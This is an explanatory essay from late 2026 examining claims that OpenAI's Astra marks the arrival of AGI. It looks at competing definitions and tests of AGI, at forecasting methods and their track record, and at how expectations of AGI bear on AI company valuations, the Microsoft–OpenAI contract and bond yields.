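At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was now more of a mission-level idea. OpenAI's official account did not use the term.

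Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, and that Nvidia had supplied more than 100,000 chips for Astra's training. Both men therefore had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang had already made the same claim in March. If he was right in March, Astra can't be the model that achieved AGI.

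Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, so a week after the launch the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found good evidence on some, including ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, but concluded that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several others. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

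Some of the older tests would be hard for any LLM to take. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which Astra could not attempt without a robot. Nils Nilsson's employment test would require it to do a wide range of paid jobs. Astra has not failed these tests, but Brockman's and Huang's claims cover abilities that nobody had tested. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model.

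A high score on one test would not fill these gaps. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on in December 2024. They had made a bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027, which the AGI Society describes as their threshold for strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are:

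- follow the plot of a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

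The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

AI has come closest on the task of formalising written proofs. Claude has translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and Astra has done the same for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the task covers arbitrary proofs, and Bastounis and colleagues found that a Lean version can prove the right theorem with a different argument from the written one. Astra's success on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games is good evidence on the video game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The recent mathematical proofs may be important enough to compare with a Nobel-winning discovery, but Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's staff redirected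 the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

Evidence on the other tasks is weaker or depends on taste. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a manager at Harvey, a legal AI company, saying Astra handled legal work like a discerning lawyer. But that praise comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and a fair test would count invented cases across many briefs. There is a reasonable case that AI has completed two of the ten tasks and an arguable case for a third, well short of the eight Brundage needs.

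The threshold is also very high. Only seven of the ten tasks are ordinary, so a system needs at least one prize-worthy achievement to reach eight. Few people could manage a prize-worthy achievement, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten tasks. Passing would be strong evidence of general ability, but failing would not show that a system was less general than a well-educated adult.

### Who moved the goalposts?

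The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, noting that he had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but invoked the ten tasks when Huang made his claim. The ten tasks predate that definition by about ten months, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. GPT-5 had also scored far below 100 on the newer definition. Still, Marcus has endorsed two standards of different difficulty, and he should say which one determines whether AGI has arrived.

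People have changed their tests after machines passed them. Passing the Turing test was considered a strong sign of AGI for decades, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, yet few researchers accepted GPT-4.5's success as proof. Some of this scepticism was justified, because the conversations lasted five minutes and much simpler chatbots had already fooled some judges with conversational tricks. Replacing a test is reasonable if a system can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. But critics who always find the fault only after a machine has passed could never be proved wrong. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by publishing their tasks and the pass mark in advance.

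Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that some people have weakened the meaning of AGI to fit benchmark scores or economic output, often when they had commercial reasons to. The economic version is older than they imply, since Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, long before today's AI companies existed. Agüera y Arcas did not lower his standard for Astra either, since he and Peter Norvig had already claimed that AI had achieved generality in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Marcus (2023) rejected that claim within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Agüera y Arcas and Marcus still hold these positions after three years of progress.

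The charge fits other cases better. Forrester calls its first stage "competent AGI", even though a system at this stage works only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Under that definition, AGI doesn't have to be general. Brockman described AGI as fuzzy instead of measuring Astra against OpenAI's charter, which is still a demanding standard.

虎嗅网's article argues that AGI hasn't arrived, because if it had, the dispute over its arrival would have ended. This doesn't follow, since people who define AGI differently can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

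### Should researchers drop the term?

Such disputes over the name are a reason to stop using it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, objects less to Chen and colleagues' answer than to their question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. On this view, people should describe the abilities separately. A reader learns much more from the claim that Astra finished nearly every level of 55 unpublished games, given a harness that preserved its reasoning, than from the claim that it is AGI.

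However, people also want to know whether a machine could do work that nobody had tested it on, and a list of separate results doesn't tell them. *Definitional alignment* takes a less drastic approach, keeping the term "AGI" but judging each claim by a named family of definitions. It finds that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested did not qualify under the human-profile definition.

The same approach gives different answers for the models of late 2026. They qualify as AGI at the lowest of Morris's levels, as earlier LLMs did. No one has shown that they meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and their low success rates on tasks from OpenAI's own researchers suggest that they don't. To meet the human-profile definition, they would need full marks in all ten abilities, including long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked entirely.

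## How far can forecasts of AGI be trusted?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined, just as claims that it has already arrived do. Published forecasts range from the next few years to the twenty-second century. Part of that range reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and part arises because forecasters are answering different questions.

### Where the dates come from

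One method is to measure a trend and extend it. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, does this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has since shortened its forecasts slightly and clarified that they assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. Extrapolation also assumes that other abilities will improve along with whatever the trend measures.

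Surveys rely on researchers' judgement of how far their own methods can advance AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest one, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They answered before the first reasoning models appeared, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers about the method instead of the date, and about three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It is hard to say whether the models of late 2026 are evidence against that view, because developers have both scaled up the old approach and added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

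The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more structured panel. Its *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy think tanks. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. Panel members have to think about their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers to the first three surveys.

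But superforecasters earned that name mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so. Their skill may not carry over to forecasting AGI decades ahead, just as a model's skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but they did much worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

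Metaculus, an online platform, lets anyone submit a forecast and combines the answers. Combining helps when people's errors are independent, but people who follow the same benchmarks may share the same errors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. It also finds the platform's definition of AGI too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

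| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes a set of tests that includes robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A system beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
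| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |

### How much of the spread is a matter of definition?

The date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which uses a very demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that met this standard in only 95% of those occupations would not qualify. More than half of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists, so the date includes the time people take to accept it.

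The date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that all this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For someone who held exactly these views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which on a straight line between the two dates happens in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

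This forecast is about 22 years later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028, but both could be right, because a company could have an Automated Coder long before any system beat the best lawyers, accountants and teachers.

Definitions explain less of the 69-year gap within the AI Impacts survey. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The researchers surveyed gave very different dates for these two nearly equivalent milestones, which suggests that the wording of a question can shift the answer by decades.

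Real disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the step from 3.4 to 8 hours would take about another nine months, so experts who put it in 2030 were forecasting a sharp slowdown. (Respondents may also not have checked that their two answers were consistent.)

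### From 16 hours to a month

METR's time horizon is the measure that people most often extrapolate to a date. In May 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to about 16 hours at 50% success. If a model had a 16-hour horizon then, and the horizon doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a working month of about 167 hours is

$$T = D \log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4D$$

That gives June 2027 if D is four months and April 2028 if D is seven. Requiring a more reliable model changes the date by at least as much. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, and would need 5.8 doublings to reach a month.

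| Starting point in May 2026 | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | April 2028 | September 2029 |

METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its November results, on a new set of tasks, put this length at about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, counting from Astra's release in September, a model would reach a working month in spring 2027.

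The calculation assumes a fixed doubling time, but the trend depends on companies continuing to increase their spending on chips, data and staff. It also treats each doubling as an equal step, which Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks contradicts. A month of work may also differ in kind from four separate weeks, because people spend part of the month learning from their own mistakes. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which that learning requires.

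Above all, it assumes that skill on clean, checkable tasks extends to messy ones. In October, the tasks from OpenAI's own researchers that agents completed half the time were only a little over two hours long, about a twentieth of a working week. If the whole gap reflected the messiness of real work, and both horizons grew at the same pace, real work would lag by 4.3 doublings, or between 17 and 30 months. The true lag may be shorter, because OpenAI's staff probably work faster than the people METR timed. But if the horizon on messy work grows more slowly, the lag will keep growing, and we won't be able to use a date for METR's tasks to predict when a model can do a month of someone's job.

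### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

The AI Futures Project now gives the time horizon less weight than another measure, because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest model, the speed-up beyond 1, or U − 1, doubles every D months until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

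$$T = D \log_2\frac{U_{\text{coder}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates that the present uplift is 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is the estimate of present uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up work. METR's follow-up trial supports a value as low as 1.04, though METR thinks the trial underestimated the benefit. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in 44 months using METR's figure and in 13 months using Anthropic's. Staff surveys cannot narrow this range much, because the programmers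 in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo counts the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

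They also adjust the model's output using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. His own estimate was 2030, which he now thinks was closer.

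### Forecasts that came true too soon

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, but AI did reach that standard by then (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The panel's 2026 forecast for METR's 80% horizon went out of date even faster. Before the survey closed in May, Mythos Preview had almost reached the level that experts expected for December.

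Forecasts for the Riemann Hypothesis were much further out. In November 2025, the Metaculus page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) listed a related question whose median date for a solution to the hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years too late, though only 21 people had answered it. A separate Metaculus question on the hypothesis had a median in the 2040s in July 2026 and 2035 just before the proof, according to both Mowshowitz (thezvi) and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many users rarely update their answers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

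Experts with no earlier forecast to update were also surprised. In October, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that Claude had tried and failed to prove it that summer. The failure of one year's best model was evidently poor evidence about what would happen in the next few months. Claude was no better at forecasting, and when asked, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

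Metaculus users' median forecast for the next solution to a Millennium problem was September 2031, with a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Even if the forecasts were well calibrated, a quarter of events would come that early. According to MathWorld, the Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" settled but has not awarded the prize, so a question that requires official recognition could resolve later. The olympiad, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results are also closely related, so together they are better evidence that people underestimated AI in mathematics than that they underestimate it everywhere.

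Sceptics made the same mistake in stronger terms. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann Hypothesis. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he lost less than six weeks before the deadline. His judgement was reasonable by the standards of the time.

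### Dates that passed

Optimists have a poor record of their own. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions, and by September it had settled five. The correct one was an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months
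- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions, chosen because they were prominent, cannot give a meaningful success rate. Two of the misses are also debatable. Companies did begin to use agents in 2025, so whether Altman was wrong depends on how much difference the agents had to make. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure covers only one AI company, but Amodei seems to have been more wrong about the date than about the direction of change.

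Forecasters who extrapolate trends have done better over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who answered a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might take over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, which still leaves any particular detail unlikely.

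The authors estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. They graded their own predictions but recorded clear misses, such as the prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

Most of the results that came earlier than forecast were in mathematics or programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Hinton's and Altman's forecasts were wrong about whole jobs, which also involve dealing with patients, colleagues and unclear goals. Forecasters on both sides seem to have assumed that AI would improve at a similar rate on all tasks. Sceptics thought hard mathematics was far off because AI was weak at ordinary work, and optimists inferred from its test scores that it would soon do ordinary work.

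### The case for slow arrival

If AGI has to match people in every occupation, the ability that improves most slowly will determine the date. Current evidence suggests this is likely to be judgement or learning on the job. METR's staff found none of the models' proposed tests useful, and most such work has no automatic check that models could be trained on. Lifland thinks a shortage of suitable data could delay even the Automated Coder if synthetic data proves unreliable. Halstead suggests progress could slow once models are limited less by their technical skill than by whether people can trust their conclusions and intentions.

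Feedback from much of the world is also slow or shifting. Inc. Russia points out that AI cannot shorten the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* contrasts prime numbers, which stay the same whatever anyone predicts, with an economy in which people change their plans when they hear a forecast. A model trained on how firms behaved under one policy may be wrong as soon as the policy changes, and the forecast itself can cause this kind of distribution shift.

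This case depends on current weaknesses lasting, and some have not lasted long. In May 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and could not use what they observed to form a plan. By September, Astra could form plans from its observations.

### The case for fast arrival

An AI that is good at AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics, may be able to help remove its own remaining weaknesses and so bring AGI closer without first being good at everything. Häggström, a mathematician, argues from the year's results in mathematics that this could begin within months. Some people replied that the Riemann Hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, granted the point but added that far more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

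There are also early signs of progress on judgement. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to pick out promising ideas. Those tasks had verifiable answers, so the skill may not extend to open-ended research. Inc. Russia reports that in late November Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. We would need to know which definition of AGI he is using to compare his estimate with the panel's.

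The AI Futures Project recently lowered its probability of a very rapid take-off, because a company must spend time training a new model before it benefits from a better training method. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind their latest models.

OpenAI's internal success rates can be used to check the fast case before any AGI date arrives. On tasks that take its researchers four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds increase by the same factor over the next seven months, the success rate will be about 66% in May 2027. A much lower rate on tasks of similar difficulty would suggest that progress on benchmarks is not carrying over to the work that the fast case depends on.

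## How do AGI claims affect investment?

Investors have to act on forecasts of AGI long before anyone can check them. If they expect a company to build a machine that can do most paid work, they will pay more for the company's shares today. AI companies with the same expectation sign contracts for computing power years before they know whether customers will pay for it. Some contracts have included terms that change when AGI arrives.

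### How a share price can include AGI

Suppose a company would be worth V₁ if it built AGI and V₀ if it did not, and investors think the chance of AGI is p. Ignoring the delay before any of this happens, they would pay about

$$V = pV_1 + (1-p)V_0$$

If investors expect a hypothetical company to be worth $5 trillion with AGI and $0.5 trillion without it, a price of $1.5 trillion implies about a 22% chance of AGI. Each additional percentage point adds $45 billion to the price. A claim that AGI is near can therefore be worth a lot to shareholders even if it changes investors' opinions only slightly.

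However, nobody can work out p from the price alone. Investors who thought the company would be worth $1 trillion without AGI would pay the same $1.5 trillion if they put p at 12.5%. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that investors expect AGI.

### How much money is involved?

The firmest figures come from Microsoft, which owns about 24% of OpenAI and sells it computing power. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, found in Microsoft's annual filing how much OpenAI contributed to its revenue, and Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) gives the figure for the following quarter. Anthropic published its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports its figures for the first half of the year, and Israel National News' *From record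 IPO to market surge* (2026) reports those for the third quarter. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend on leaks, such as the one in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | Annual filing, which includes audited accounts |
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Quarterly filing, normally unaudited |
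| Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Share prospectus; half-year accounts are often unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic's computing costs, January to September 2026 | about $14 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source, through Reuters |

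At the latest quarter's pace, Microsoft would receive $40 billion a year from OpenAI. If the leaked revenue figure is right, that is about 80% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI also buys computing power elsewhere, so it would need investors' money to pay for much of its growth. Anthropic looks healthier, as the share of its revenue spent on computing fell from about 55% in the first half of the year to about 30% in the third quarter. It reported an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half, although companies choose which costs to leave out of an adjusted figure.

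Commitments to future spending are much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That is more than six years of payments at the current rate. If demand is lower than expected, OpenAI will still be committed to buying the services, and Microsoft may already have built data centres to provide them.

Some of the money AI companies raise also goes back to their investors as payment for chips and computing power. Alongside its share sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, several of which sell chips or computing power to AI companies. This is nearly twice what Anthropic spent on computing in nine months. A supplier may have good reason to invest in a growing customer, but such deals make sales a less reliable sign of demand from outside the industry. If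 AI companies ran into trouble, their suppliers would lose both sales and investments.

### The contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by reference to "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars.

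A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved it once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information described documents containing this definition in December 2024, but the agreement itself was not public. Profit is easier to measure than general ability, but a narrow product could reach the threshold if enough people paid for it, and a general system could miss it if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

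Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might do so prematurely. In October 2025, the two companies changed the terms, which Microsoft (2025) set out as follows:

- an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI
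- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The last term gave OpenAI a strong reason to want AGI verified early, even though the panel removed its power to end the payments by itself. The payments are reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $10 billion a year on revenue of $50 billion.

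The companies removed the incentive in April 2026. Under the new terms announced by Microsoft (2026), the payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position said it gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause seems to have been OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon's cloud rather than a belief that AGI was close.

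Greg Brockman's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore had no bearing on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may still depend on AGI. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares or reached an AGI milestone. Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice* says OpenAI's Sam Altman denied the report about AGI. Filings examined by GeekWire confirm that either a stock-market listing or a second event can oblige Amazon to pay the rest, but Amazon blacked out the definition of the second event, so shareholders can't tell what it is.

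### Is AI spending a trillion-dollar bet?

Gary Marcus has described the industry's spending as a trillion-dollar bet. The argument is that companies are spending so much because they expect ever larger LLMs to lead to AGI, but scaling won't produce AGI because LLMs are still unreliable on cases unlike their training data. Without AGI, the argument goes, the industry can't earn enough to repay the money.

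The common reply is that existing uses may be enough to justify the investment. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and much of its growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool. Programmers will pay for such a tool even if it can't do anyone's whole job.

A rough calculation shows how much growth investors need. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Assume that in five years it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and that investors then pay 20 times annual profit for its shares, which makes the company worth five times its revenue. If investors also want a return of 10% a year, the revenue they need is

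$$\frac{1.5 \times 1.1^5}{5} \approx 0.48 \text{ trillion dollars a year}$$

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about 48% a year for five years. That is much slower than its recent growth, but it would leave Anthropic with about 30% more revenue than Microsoft has now. Growing that much would probably require AI to do a great deal outside programming, where the evidence that it works well is weaker. The calculation does not assume a machine that outperforms people at most paid work.

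The reply is therefore strongest against the claim that only AGI could justify the spending. It doesn't show that current prices are right, because a few years of slower growth would make them too high. OpenAI's position is harder to defend based on its current sales if it really pays most of its revenue to one supplier.

Investors could lose money even if Marcus is wrong about the technology and companies do build AGI. If several companies built it at about the same time, competition could pass most of the benefit on to customers. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites two studies which found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones.

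### Why AGI should raise interest rates

AGI would affect the whole economy, so some economists look for signs of it in government bonds instead of AI shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. The reasoning follows from a standard model of saving, which can be written approximately as

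$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later. g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%, because those who will soon be much richer have little reason to save. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of catastrophe is 5%, the rate is 8%, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. The model therefore predicts higher rates whether people expect AI to turn out very well or very badly.

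*AGI and the EMH*, the forum version of the argument, reported that real interest rates have historically been correlated with later growth. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. The paper concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within ten years, because rates at the time were too low to fit that expectation. Anyone who disagreed with the markets could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

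But a confident trader may avoid that bet because it can lose money for years before other investors change their minds. Government borrowing and central banks also affect interest rates, so rates are at best a rough measure of what investors believe about AI.

### What happened to bond yields around model releases?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) instead compares US bond yields before and after each of 30 major model releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The same was true of yields on TIPS, government bonds that protect the holder against inflation, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

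Yields fell, but Chow and his colleagues' argument implies that they should have risen if the releases made transformative AI seem closer. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall using an economic model like the one above. On this reading, investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or their estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity. The 2026 version finds that yields fell mainly around releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast, which is evidence against the explanation that the new AI models disappointed investors.

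The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Björkegren calculates that the 2025 estimates add up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term yields over 2023 and 2024, when yields averaged about 4.25%. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explained the whole fall, the yearly chance would have had to drop by 3 percentage points, so it must have started at 3% or more. A constant 3% a year amounts to about a 60% chance over 30 years, and few people would expect bond investors in 2022 to have held that view.

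The model also treats everyone in the economy as one average person, so it can't represent a future in which AI makes company owners richer and workers poorer. In that future, owners might save most of their gains, and workers might save more in case they lost their jobs. Either would push interest rates down, so investors could expect transformative AI and still accept lower yields.

Björkegren repeated the study with more releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight ones. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around a typical open one. When he pooled the releases, the effect was close to zero. Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted in much the same way around both kinds of release, so a belief that AGI had come closer does not explain the difference. He also found no meaningful link between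 the change in yields and the direction in which the forecasts moved, which conflicts with a later result from Andrews and Farboodi. The two studies used different sets of releases, which may explain the conflict.

Both results depend on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds. Björkegren follows yields for 15 trading days on each side of a release, or 31 days including the release date. His 47 windows add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number of trading days in the period, so many of the windows overlap. His method allows for this, but with so much of the period inside some window, it is difficult to separate the effect of the releases from that of other events. Yields seem to have moved around the releases, but it remains unclear whether expectations of AGI moved them.

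### What moved AI shares in late 2026?

Even a sharp change in Nvidia's share price after Jensen Huang's AGI claim on 6 September would be hard to attribute to the claim, which was not new. Investors were also already reacting to the release of GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

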